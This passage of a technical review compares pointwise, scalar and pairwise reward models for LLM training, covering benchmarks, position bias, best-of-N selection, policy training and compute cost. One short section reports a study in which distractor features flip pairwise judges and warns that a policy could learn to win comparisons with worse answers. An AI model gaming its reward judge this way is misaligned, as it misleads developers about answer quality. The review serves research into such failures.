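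Finer scores also help in training. A rollout counts as wrong if its score exactly equals the opposite-side mean, which rarely happens when scores vary continuously. However, the method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

### Scores that bunch at the extremes

Probabilities give finer scores only if they are spread out between 0 and 1. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise model on HelpSteer3 data to reason in writing and then predict a quality label, such as 1, 2 or 3. They used the probability the model gave to the label for a good answer as the reward. They found that 42.3% of these probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, with only 11.7% in between. They attribute this to the written reasoning, which usually determines the label before the model predicts it.

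GRPO handles such scores badly in two ways. If four answers score 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.02, the poor answer accounts for most of the spread, so the three good ones get nearly identical advantages of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57. If the last answer also scores 0.98, the answer at 0.99 gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, although a difference of 0.01 may be noise.

The finding doesn't carry over directly to IRPM or PaTaRM. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer to reproduce labels and used a word's probability as the score, whereas IRPM and PaTaRM train with a reward based on pairs and use the number the model writes. The finding is more relevant to Rubric-ARROW, whose scorer also writes a rationale for each criterion. If the rationale comes before the verdict, it could push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 in the same way. A weighted average over several criteria would still take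 more distinct values than a single probability, and the InfoBench result shows that some useful variation remains.

Averaging more probabilities may not fix the problem. When each probability is already close to 0 or 1, the average is little more than a count of the votes. Wang and colleagues trained policies with a pairwise judge, using either the average of its probabilities or a majority vote as the reward. Averaging produced worse policies on all four benchmarks they report. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's, the win rate was 30.1% with averaging and 32.8% with voting.

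## Testing the scorer against scalar models and pairwise judges

It is hard to judge a training method from a leaderboard, because the models on it differ in size, starting model and data. Reward-model papers also list general models for reference, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these date from 2024 and are now only of historical interest. A few experiments give better evidence, because they change how a model scores answers and keep most other things the same.

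### Against scalar models trained on the same pairs

Jian and colleagues trained scalar Bradley–Terry models from the same Qwen3 models as PaTaRM and on the same pairs. The results are in per cent:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench medium | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 62.8 |
| 8B, scalar | 86.3 | 70.3 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 56.2 |
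| 8B, PaTaRM | 84.3 | 78.7 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 81.9 | 73.2 | 81.0 | 73.8 | 64.9 |
| 14B, scalar | 89.9 | 70.9 | 85.8 | 70.7 | 56.2 |
| 14B, PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 81.0 | 73.0 |

The scalar models outscore PaTaRM on RewardBench by 2.0 and 2.7 points, but PaTaRM outscores them on RM-Bench by 8.4 and 9.4. In RM-Bench's easy cases, the correct answer also has the more attractive style, while in the hard cases the wrong answer does. From the easy cases to the hard ones, the smaller scalar model's score drops by 28.4 points and PaTaRM's by 8.1. The scalar model has evidently learned to use style as a sign of quality.

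Results on RewardBench divide similarly by category. At 8B parameters, the scalar model leads by 8.7 points on ordinary chat and 5.3 on tricky chat, while PaTaRM leads by 5.8 on reasoning, where working through an answer can expose a mistake.

PaTaRM's deficit on RewardBench may partly come from ties. The benchmark gives ties no credit, and Jian and colleagues don't specify how they counted them. IRPM tied on 5.0% of RewardBench pairs. At that rate, giving no credit instead of half credit would lower the score by 2.5 points, which is more than PaTaRM's deficit at 8B.

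Both scalar models score lower on RM-Bench than the untrained models they started from. Jian and colleagues read this as a sign that scalar training damages broader reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the untrained models write an evaluation before scoring, which the scalar models can't do. The experiment also compares two complete training recipes, since only PaTaRM had a warm-up and written criteria.

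IRPM offers a cleaner test because it has no warm-up. Song and colleagues trained three kinds of model from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 human-labelled pairs:

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

IRPM beats the scalar model by more than five points on each benchmark. (A regression baseline, which a later section takes up, did worse than all three.)

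Part of this advantage comes from writing an evaluation. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the IRPM reward but had it write only a score, its average fell from 74.0% to 71.6%. Most of the drop was on JudgeBench, where the model judged about 13 fewer of the 350 pairs correctly. The 2.4-point drop is less than half of the 5.5-point gap between IRPM and the scalar model, so something else probably helps too. IRPM may benefit from being able to judge answers when training begins, whereas the scalar model starts with an untrained scoring layer. However, the drop and the gap come from models of different sizes, and the score-only model may still have reasoned in Qwen3's separate thinking stage.

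GPT-5 read 2,000 of the evaluations and guessed each score from the text alone. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores, so the evaluations at least agree with the scores. This agreement is useful to a developer who wants to know why an answer scored badly, but it doesn't prove that the written reasons produced the score. A model could determine the score early and then write a justification to match.

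### Against pairwise judges trained on the same pairs

In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, IRPM's average is only 0.6 points below the pairwise judge's, because it scores 4.7 points lower on RM-Bench but 3.5 points higher on JudgeBench. The RM-Bench difference is more reliable, since 3.5 points on JudgeBench is about 12 pairs.

IRPM's win on JudgeBench also depends on the half credit it gets for ties, which made up 9.0% of these pairs. Without that credit, its accuracy would be 70.1%, one point below the judge's. Half credit is fair if the judge was tested on each pair in one order, but generous if it had to be right in both orders, which is JudgeBench's own rule. Song and colleagues don't specify which rule they applied to the judge.

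A further test on Qwen3-8B matches the number of evaluations that each model samples per pair during training. A pairwise judge spends them all on the pair, while IRPM spends half on each answer. The figures are again averages over RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Evaluations per pair | Pairwise judge | IRPM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.5 | 71.6 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 1.4 |

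The judge leads by one or two points at every budget. Its budget is slightly larger than the table shows, because each of its evaluations processes both answers.

### One model reading one answer or two

PaTaRM allows pointwise scoring and pairwise judging to be compared using the same weights. Without further training, Jian and colleagues gave the finished model, which had only scored single answers, a prompt containing both answers in a pair.

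| Test | 8B, one answer | 8B, both | 14B, one answer | 14B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| RM-Bench | 78.7 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench chat | 66.4 | 74.5 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| RM-Bench code | 70.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 76.7 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 90.2 | 91.9 | 91.1 | 91.8 |
| RM-Bench safety | 88.1 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 87.7 |

Accuracy rises by 2.5 to 3.2 points overall. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, since the overall RM-Bench scores had standard deviations of at most 0.4 points over four runs.

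The gain is about eight points on chat, but safety shows a loss. A plausible reason is that chat quality is a matter of degree, so a second answer gives the model something to compare against. Safety has a more definite standard, whether the answer should have refused, and PaTaRM's fixed rubric already includes it, so a second answer adds little and may distract the model.

The two-answer prompt also makes PaTaRM use the same extra criteria for both answers. Some of the improvement may come from these shared criteria, and a pointwise model with one rubric per prompt could get that benefit without taking both answers as input.

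### Prompted rubrics and the gain from training

Jiang and colleagues found a much larger gap in the Rubric-ARROW experiments, where judges applied rubrics either to both answers together or to each one separately. In the table below, "Commercial" means their prompted pipeline of GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The last two columns show Rubric-ARROW, which is pointwise, before and after reinforcement learning.

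| Benchmark | Commercial, pairwise | Commercial, pointwise | Qwen3-8B, pairwise | Qwen3-8B, pointwise | Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | Rubric-ARROW, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat | 79.6 | 51.7 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench tricky chat | 79.2 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 79.2 |
| FollowBench | 83.2 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 57.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| PPE-IFEval | 61.0 | 26.4 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 69.5 | 72.6 |
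| InfoBench | 82.2 | 44.8 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 75.9 | 82.1 |
| IFBench | 66.2 | 33.6 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 65.5 | 68.2 |
| RM-Bench chat | 67.9 | 37.8 | 64.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 42.5 | 14.8 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.6 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 62.9 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 71.4 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 55.5 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Average | 71.3 | 42.1 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |

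Pointwise scoring lowers performance by 29.2 points with the commercial models but by only 1.6 with Qwen3-8B, where it improves performance in three of the ten rows. So the drop to 42.1% can't be a general property of scoring answers separately.

Ties could account for the whole drop if they occurred in about 41% of cases and the commercial pipeline ranked untied answers as accurately as its pairwise version. That rate is high but not absurd, since Rubric-ARROW's scorer tied on more than a quarter of InfoBench and IFBench cases when it gave plain yes-or-no verdicts. The Qwen3-8B pipeline may have avoided most ties by using word probabilities, although Jiang and colleagues don't state this.

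Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 3.8 points and improved every row, with the largest gains on tricky chat (8.2 points) and RewardBench 2's focus category (7.5). The warm-up, which trained the model on verdicts from GPT-5-mini, added 12.0 points over the prompted pointwise Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came before reinforcement learning on comparisons began.

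### Why a second answer helps

A pairwise judge can use the second answer as a reference. If two solutions to a mathematics problem reach different results, at least one is wrong, and the judge can look for the mistake at the line where they diverge. A model that reads only one solution has to find the mistake without this comparison.

Reading both answers together can also cancel errors. Suppose each score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors for the two answers have correlation $\rho$. If the errors are normally distributed and the true gap is $\Delta$, the better answer scores higher with probability

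$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

When the model scores two responses in separate evaluations, the errors from strictness or leniency are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), and a gap of one standard deviation gives 76% accuracy. When it scores them together, unusual strictness lowers both scores. If this raises the correlation to $\rho = 0.5$, accuracy rises to 84%, even though the individual scores are no more accurate.

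The scores in *J1* fit this account. One of its pairwise variants writes a score for each answer, and the gaps between its scores for chosen and rejected answers are larger than the pointwise model's. The pointwise model also writes shorter evaluations, at 300 to 400 tokens against about 500, because it doesn't compare answers.

The advantage extends beyond written evaluations. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two small scorers to judge vehicles in computer-generated driving videos. Both used the same frozen image model and the same pairs. The scorer that saw two images together was right on 95% of test pairs, and the one that scored each image alone was right on 91%.

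That study's conditions suited pairwise comparison unusually well. Both images in a pair showed the same vehicle in the same frame, and the worse one came from a video generated with less guidance, so almost nothing differed except quality. The pointwise scorer was also handicapped because its scores had to lie between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore could not give a preference a probability above $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, even for obvious pairs, and training kept pushing scores apart on pairs that the scorer already ranked correctly. The four-point gap might have been smaller if the scores had been unbounded.

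### Position bias

The price of reading two answers together is that one of them has to come first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer whenever

$$s_1 - s_2 + b > 0$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the merits it sees in the two answers and $b$ is a bonus for coming first. If $b = 1$ and the answers have merits of 7 and 6.4, whichever comes first wins. Swapping the order reverses the verdict on every pair whose merits differ by less than $b$, so position bias does most of its damage on close pairs. A pointwise model can't have this bias, but close pairs are also where it produces ties.

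*J1* measured both failures in models that it trained on the same 22,000 pairs. Its strict measure, consistent accuracy, counts a pairwise judge as correct only if it is right in both orders, and a pointwise model only if it scores the better answer strictly higher. The table also includes a lenient measure, which averages the judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives the pointwise model half credit for ties. All figures are percentages.

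| Model | PPE correctness, strict | Flips or ties | Lenient | JudgeBench, strict | Flips or ties | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 54.9 |
| 8B pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 57.3 |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.5 |
| 8B pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 59.8 |
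| 8B pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| 70B pairwise, trained on both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.8 |
| 70B pointwise, trained | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

On the strict measure, the smaller pointwise model scores far higher than every pairwise judge of its size. But this measure requires a pairwise judge to be right in both orders, so a judge that guesses afresh each time succeeds only 25% of the time, while a pointwise model that guesses and never ties is right 50% of the time. On the lenient measure, the two designs score almost the same on PPE, while on JudgeBench the pointwise model leads by about three points at 8B and trails by 2.5 at 70B.

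Training raised the smaller pointwise model's strict accuracy on JudgeBench by 11.4 points, but its lenient accuracy by only about two. Training mostly replaced ties with rankings, and many of those rankings were wrong. The share of pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from 26.8% to 34.3%.

Accuracy in a single order can hide position bias. On PPE, each judge's accuracy differs by less than one point between the two orders, yet swapping the answers changes up to 44% of a judge's verdicts. The better answer probably comes first about as often as second, so the bias helps accuracy about as much as it hurts. The bias is visible on JudgeBench, where the untrained judge scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other.

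*J1* tries two remedies for position bias. The first is to train the judge on both orders of every pair in the same batch. The second adds a consistency reward, which the judge earns only if it is right in both orders. This reward cut contradictory verdicts on PPE from 36.8% to 28.7%, but average accuracy stayed at about 58%. Position bias remained with both remedies. On JudgeBench, the judge trained on both orders was 11.7 points more accurate in one order, and the judge with the consistency reward was 12.3 points more accurate in the other.

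Zhang and colleagues remove the bias by construction. Their network computes a number $s_{12}$ for the images in one order and $s_{21}$ for the reverse, and the preference probability is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_{12} - s_{21}}{2}\right)$$

If the true difference is $d$ and being placed first adds $b$, then $s_{12} = d + b$ and $s_{21} = -d + b$. Half their difference is $d$, which removes the bonus. This adds little computation in their design because only a small final network runs twice, whereas a generative judge would have to write two full evaluations.

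### Distracting features

Pairwise comparison has another weakness, which swapping the order of the answers doesn't fix. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied distractors, features that appeal to a judge without making an answer better. Adding them flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on absolute scores. They warn that a language model could learn to produce such features and win comparisons even when its answers are worse.

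Seeing two answers side by side makes a real mistake easier to notice, but it probably makes a distractor easier to notice too. When the answers are nearly equal in substance, a confident tone in one of them may be the most noticeable difference. Absolute scores could also seem robust partly because they are insensitive, since a small change in an answer, good or bad, often doesn't change its score on a coarse scale.

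PaTaRM's results partly support this worry. On RM-Bench's hard cases, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, showing the 8-billion-parameter model both answers instead of one added only 0.9 points, compared with 4.8 on the medium cases. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on the hard cases and 3.7 on the medium ones, so distraction hardly reduced the benefit of seeing both answers.

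## Using the scores to select answers and train a policy

A developer can use a reward model's scores to pick the best of several sampled answers or to train a policy. Selection is the simpler test of the reward model because the scores affect only which answer is chosen.

### Choosing the best of eight answers

Jian and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from GPT-4o-mini and from the much weaker Qwen3-4B. PaTaRM and the scalar models trained on the same pairs then each picked one answer. In the table, the AlpacaEval score is the percentage of prompts on which a judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the chosen answer to one from GPT-4.1-nano. MT-Bench rates answers out of 10, and InfoBench measures the percentage of an instruction's requirements that an answer meets. IFEval uses a program to check explicit instructions such as word limits, and the table gives its results per prompt and per instruction.

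| Answers from | Selected by | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | InfoBench | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Random choice | 57.93 | 8.81 | 88.55 | 78.74 | 84.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Scalar, 8B | 59.88 | 9.07 | 89.42 | 80.41 | 85.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PaTaRM, 8B | 59.94 | 9.13 | 89.86 | 79.85 | 85.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Scalar, 14B | 60.31 | 9.09 | 89.57 | 80.59 | 85.85 |
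| GPT-4o-mini | PaTaRM, 14B | 61.18 | 9.16 | 90.58 | 81.15 | 86.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | Random choice | 14.21 | 7.04 | 84.06 | 66.54 | 74.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | Scalar, 8B | 14.66 | 7.06 | 84.20 | 76.52 | 82.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | PaTaRM, 8B | 19.99 | 7.58 | 87.05 | 78.56 | 83.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Scalar, 14B | 15.65 | 7.72 | 85.80 | 75.42 | 81.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | PaTaRM, 14B | 20.30 | 7.59 | 87.83 | 78.56 | 84.17 |

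PaTaRM leads in 18 of the 20 comparisons with a scalar model of the same size, but many of the leads are tiny. With GPT-4o-mini's answers, the two 8B models score nearly the same, and the scalar one does slightly better on IFEval prompts. With Qwen3-4B's answers, PaTaRM leads by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval, or about 43 of its 805 prompts.

When choosing among Qwen3-4B's answers, the scalar model raised IFEval accuracy by ten points over a random choice, but raised the AlpacaEval score by less than half a point. It could evidently select answers that followed instructions but not those GPT-4.1 would rate highest. Although the scalar models had also beaten PaTaRM on RewardBench, that lead did not carry over to selecting answers.

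A simple model explains why the choice of answers matters so much. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the selected answer is better than the average answer by

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma_q\,m_N$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread in the quality of the answers and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is 1.42 for eight. A better scorer raises $\rho$, but this gains little if all eight answers are about equally good. GPT-4o-mini's answers probably vary less than Qwen3-4B's, which would leave less room for any scorer to help.

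### Training policies to follow instructions

In policy training, the scorer's errors also affect which answers the model writes next. Jian and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, using the 8B PaTaRM as the reward model and sampling four answers per prompt. They compared these policies with ones trained by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and GRPO using a public scalar reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B.

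| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, InfoBench | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Qwen3-14B, InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.4 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| GRPO with Skywork | 46.7 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| GRPO with PaTaRM | 49.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

The paper's headline improvement of 13.6% is roughly the average of four very different relative gains. On Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the gains are 22.7% and 26.4%. On Qwen3-14B they are 2.1% and 2.9%.

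Training with Skywork's scalar reward also produced much of the improvement. On the weaker policy, it raised IFEval by 6.6 points and InfoBench by 12.0, while PaTaRM raised them by 9.1 and 17.6. PaTaRM's advantage was 2.5 points on IFEval and 5.6 on InfoBench for the weaker policy, and 1.1 and 1.4 for the stronger one.

Even this difference can't be attributed to training a generative model on pairs, because Skywork starts from Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen3 and learned from a different selection of pairs. PaTaRM also scored the answers with a fixed rubric for instruction following, which covers whether an answer includes everything requested and avoids everything prohibited, much the same things that IFEval and InfoBench measure. The best-of-8 test is the better-controlled comparison, although it involves no policy training.

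Jiang and colleagues used Rubric-ARROW to select DPO training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They scored a set of answers to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as the chosen and rejected answers. Training on these pairs raised the IFEval average from 77.3% to 80.7%. From the same starting point, training on pairs selected by a Skywork scalar model lowered it to 76.0%, although that figure comes from an earlier paper and the conditions may differ.

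With GRPO, the policy also reached 80.7% on IFEval, so generating and scoring new answers throughout training did not raise that score further. The average over IFEval and AlpacaEval rose from 56.1 to 65.4, versus 63.0 with Skywork and 63.2 with *RM-R1*, the pairwise judge from Chen and colleagues.

Rubric-ARROW reached 63.6 with only its warm-up, which trains the scorer to imitate GPT-5-mini's verdicts. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came before the scorer's reinforcement learning on comparisons.

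### Training policies on questions with known answers

Mathematics offers a harder comparison, because a program can check the final result and give a reward of 1 or 0. Jian and colleagues trained two policies on 11,973 problems and tested them on Math-500 and on GSM-8K, a set of school-level word problems. The results are in per cent:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B, Math-500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM-8K | Qwen3-0.6B, Math-500 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-8K |
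|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.0 | 89.8 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
| Skywork | 93.6 | 93.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 |
| Checking the result | 95.0 | 90.6 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| PaTaRM | 95.2 | 94.3 | 78.0 | 81.0 |

Surprisingly, PaTaRM beats a reward that is right by definition. One likely reason is that checking the result often gives GRPO nothing to learn from, because every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If each of a policy's four attempts independently has a 90% chance of being right, a group contains both right and wrong results only 34% of the time. PaTaRM can still distinguish between correct solutions by their reasoning.

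Skywork also beat the check on GSM-8K with the larger policy, which fits this explanation, but it did worse than the check in the other three columns. On Math-500 with the 8B policy, PaTaRM leads the check by only one problem. These results are also from step 96, an early point in training that Jian and colleagues chose to save compute. The check might catch up with more training or more attempts per problem.

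Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, using the 32B IRPM to score its answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%. Averaging four scores for each answer raised it to 56.6%. With one score per answer, the policy did better than those trained with a 27B Skywork scalar model or with RRM, a pairwise judge, but it did better than the policy trained with RM-R1 only when four scores were averaged.

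With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An earlier project that trained on WebInstruct with the correct answers reached 66.6% and 43.4%, and IRPM used only a quarter of those questions. A comparison-trained scorer can therefore replace an answer key fairly well, at least when it is much larger than the policy. A 32B model can often solve a question itself and recognise the right answer, so part of the gain may come from transferring a large model's knowledge to a small one. These results are weaker evidence for essays or advice, where developers most need a reward model.

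### What the scorer costs

Song and colleagues also timed the whole procedure for three designs trained from Qwen3-32B on the same data. They trained each reward model on eight GPUs. During policy training, eight GPUs trained the policy and another eight ran the reward model. The last three rows are based on their measurements.

| | Scalar model | Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | IRPM |
|---|---|---|---|
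| Reward-model training, hours | 21 | 60 | 82 |
| Policy training, hours | 38 | 108 | 47 |
| Reward model's time per policy step, seconds | 133 | 560 | 210 |
| Total for one policy, hours | 59 | 168 | 129 |
| Total for two policies, hours | 97 | 276 | 176 |
| GPU-hours for one policy | 776 | 2,208 | 1,408 |

IRPM takes 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but saves 61 hours on each policy run, so it takes less time overall even if only one policy is trained. The scalar model still takes by far the least time, mostly because the model itself trains faster. A policy run takes only nine hours longer with IRPM than with the scalar model.

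IRPM can score answers with fewer calls than RRM, but its best MMLU-Pro result, 56.6%, did not use fewer calls. Song and colleagues count 8 calls for IRPM to score eight answers, against 32 for RRM, which compares each answer with four others. Averaging four IRPM scores per answer also takes 32 calls, and they describe the 56.6% result as using the same budget as the pairwise judges.

RRM is also a weak baseline for the number of calls. It uses 32 calls for eight answers, while comparing every pair once would take only 28. Pointwise scoring takes eight, so for a group this small it uses 3.5 times fewer calls than comparing every pair.

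PaTaRM's overhead relative to scalar models was also moderate. Jian and colleagues report that at 8B, a training step took 1,230 seconds with PaTaRM, 25% more than the 987 seconds with a scalar model. At 14B, it took 1,599 seconds, 39% more than the scalar model's 1,149.

Generative models also differ widely in speed. Jiang and colleagues report that Rubric-ARROW processed 100 samples in 28 seconds, while two 7B versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds. The RM-R1 times come from another paper, so different hardware could explain part of the gap.

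### Keeping comparisons during policy training

An alternative is to keep the pairwise judge and make its comparisons use less compute or provide more information. Each answer still needs its own reward, and these methods differ in how much information that reward carries.

A knockout tournament among eight answers takes seven comparisons. If the reward is the number of rounds won, the answers get 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so half tie at the bottom. The second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, and then it receives the same reward as the worst. Further rounds reduce this unfairness but add comparisons.

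Using one of the eight answers as a reference also takes seven comparisons. Each answer's reward then depends only on whether it beats the reference. If the reference is the best or worst of the eight, which happens in a quarter of groups, the other seven all receive the same reward.

Wang and colleagues propose two versions of ranking-based reward construction (RRC). In the first, the judge compares the sampled answers with one another, and an answer's reward is its number of wins. If repeated judgments form a cycle, an adjustment searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. In the second, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers that a reference model generated in advance.

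Both versions of RRC were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8B reward models trained on the same preferences. The baseline uses the same generative judge, but its reward is the probability that the answer beats a single reference answer. The call counts are for eight sampled answers and, in the first version of RRC, a comparison of every pair.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Judge calls for eight answers |
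|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 8 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 8 |
| Wins against the other answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 28 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 64 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 512 |

The often quoted rise from 35.8% to 41.3% thus compares a method that uses 8 judge calls with one that uses 512. Counting wins without repeated votes accounts for 2.9 to 3.6 points of that rise. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the version that needs less compute, but anchors save calls only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ of them for $m$ sampled answers. With eight anchors and eight answers, they more than double the number of calls.

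The baseline is also weak for this question, because neither it nor the scalar model is a generative model trained to score single answers. The experiment shows that a pairwise judge works better when it ranks answers than when its confidence is used as a score, but not that ranking beats a scorer such as IRPM.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts also reflect how much better one answer is. That holds only if the judge is inconsistent on close pairs. A perfectly consistent judge produces a plain ranking, which hides the gaps. Suppose four answers deserve 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2:

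| Quality | 9 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from the scores | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −1.73 |
| Advantage from win counts | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Win counts discourage the third answer, although it is nearly as good as the first. This helps if the small differences are real and the developer wants the policy to learn them, but it amplifies mistakes if they aren't real. Anchors retain more information about quality, since two good answers can both beat all eight anchors. But once the policy has improved so much that every answer in a group beats all eight, the group gives GRPO no signal.

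### Comparisons under each criterion

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of answers separately under each criterion of a rubric. With eight answers and about four criteria, this takes 112 calls. The answers' win rates form a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion.

The method gives more weight to criteria that separate the current answers and less to those that duplicate others, and combines these weights with the importance assigned when the rubric was written. It then constructs an ideal profile from the best value in each column and an anti-ideal profile from the worst. If $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are answer $i$'s distances from the two, its reward is

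$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

All the methods in the next table trained Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO build rewards from tournaments. DAPO, a relative of GRPO, was the best of the ordinary pointwise methods. Shen and colleagues give no figure where a cell in the last column is empty.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average | Judge tokens, billions |
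|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 | 2.00 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 83.45 | 40.90 | 61.09 | 63.47 | 62.23 | 0.52 |
| RRC, wins against other answers | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 | 0.58 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 76.56 | 33.66 | 59.63 | 61.43 | 57.82 | |
| ArenaRL | 76.04 | 34.82 | 61.87 | 61.73 | 58.62 | |
| MatrixReward from pointwise scores | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 | |
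| DAPO, pointwise | 68.22 | 33.45 | 61.07 | 61.63 | 56.09 | 0.07 |

Building the same matrix from pointwise scores lowers the average from 63.02 to 57.86. This is the most direct measurement of what comparisons add during policy training, since the rest of the method stays the same. The two tournament methods score about three to four points below RRC's full set of comparisons, which gives a first estimate of the loss from these shortcuts.

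However, comparisons help mainly on two benchmarks. MatrixReward gains 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard from using comparisons, but only 1.4 on WildBench and 1.9 on WritingBench. The judge compares two answers in the first two benchmarks, while it usually scores each answer on its own in the other two. The same model judged both the training answers and the benchmarks, so a policy trained on its comparisons was trained on the same kind of judgment that the first two benchmarks use.

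The pattern is more extreme with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy. MatrixReward beats DAPO by 32.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 1.1 on WildBench. Human evaluation, or at least evaluation by an unrelated model, would show how much of this difference reflects better answers.

The pointwise scores were also at a disadvantage because the judge was a general model that had been prompted, but not trained, to score answers. The Rubric-ARROW experiments showed that prompted models can lose much of their accuracy when they score answers separately. A trained scorer might close part of the 5.2-point gap.

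### Choosing between scores and comparisons

Group size is the main practical consideration in choosing between a pointwise scorer and pairwise comparison. With 8 answers per prompt, comparing every pair takes 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each answer once, and with 16, 7.5 times as many, so a pointwise scorer is the better choice for large groups. It also suits a developer who will train several policies with it or who has to filter answers that arrive one at a time.

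Comparisons are more attractive for small groups and open-ended writing, where a second answer helps the judge most. They also need no reward-model training if a strong general model can act as judge. The version of MatrixReward that judges all criteria in one call keeps most of the full version's benefit with about a quarter of the tokens, so it is a more sensible default. It still uses about seven times as many judge tokens as pointwise scoring.

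A scalar model is still a reasonable choice when compute is scarce and the training pairs closely resemble the answers it will score. The production chat system described in *CharacterFlywheel* trains its policy on scores from a pointwise scalar model and uses a pairwise model as an additional check.

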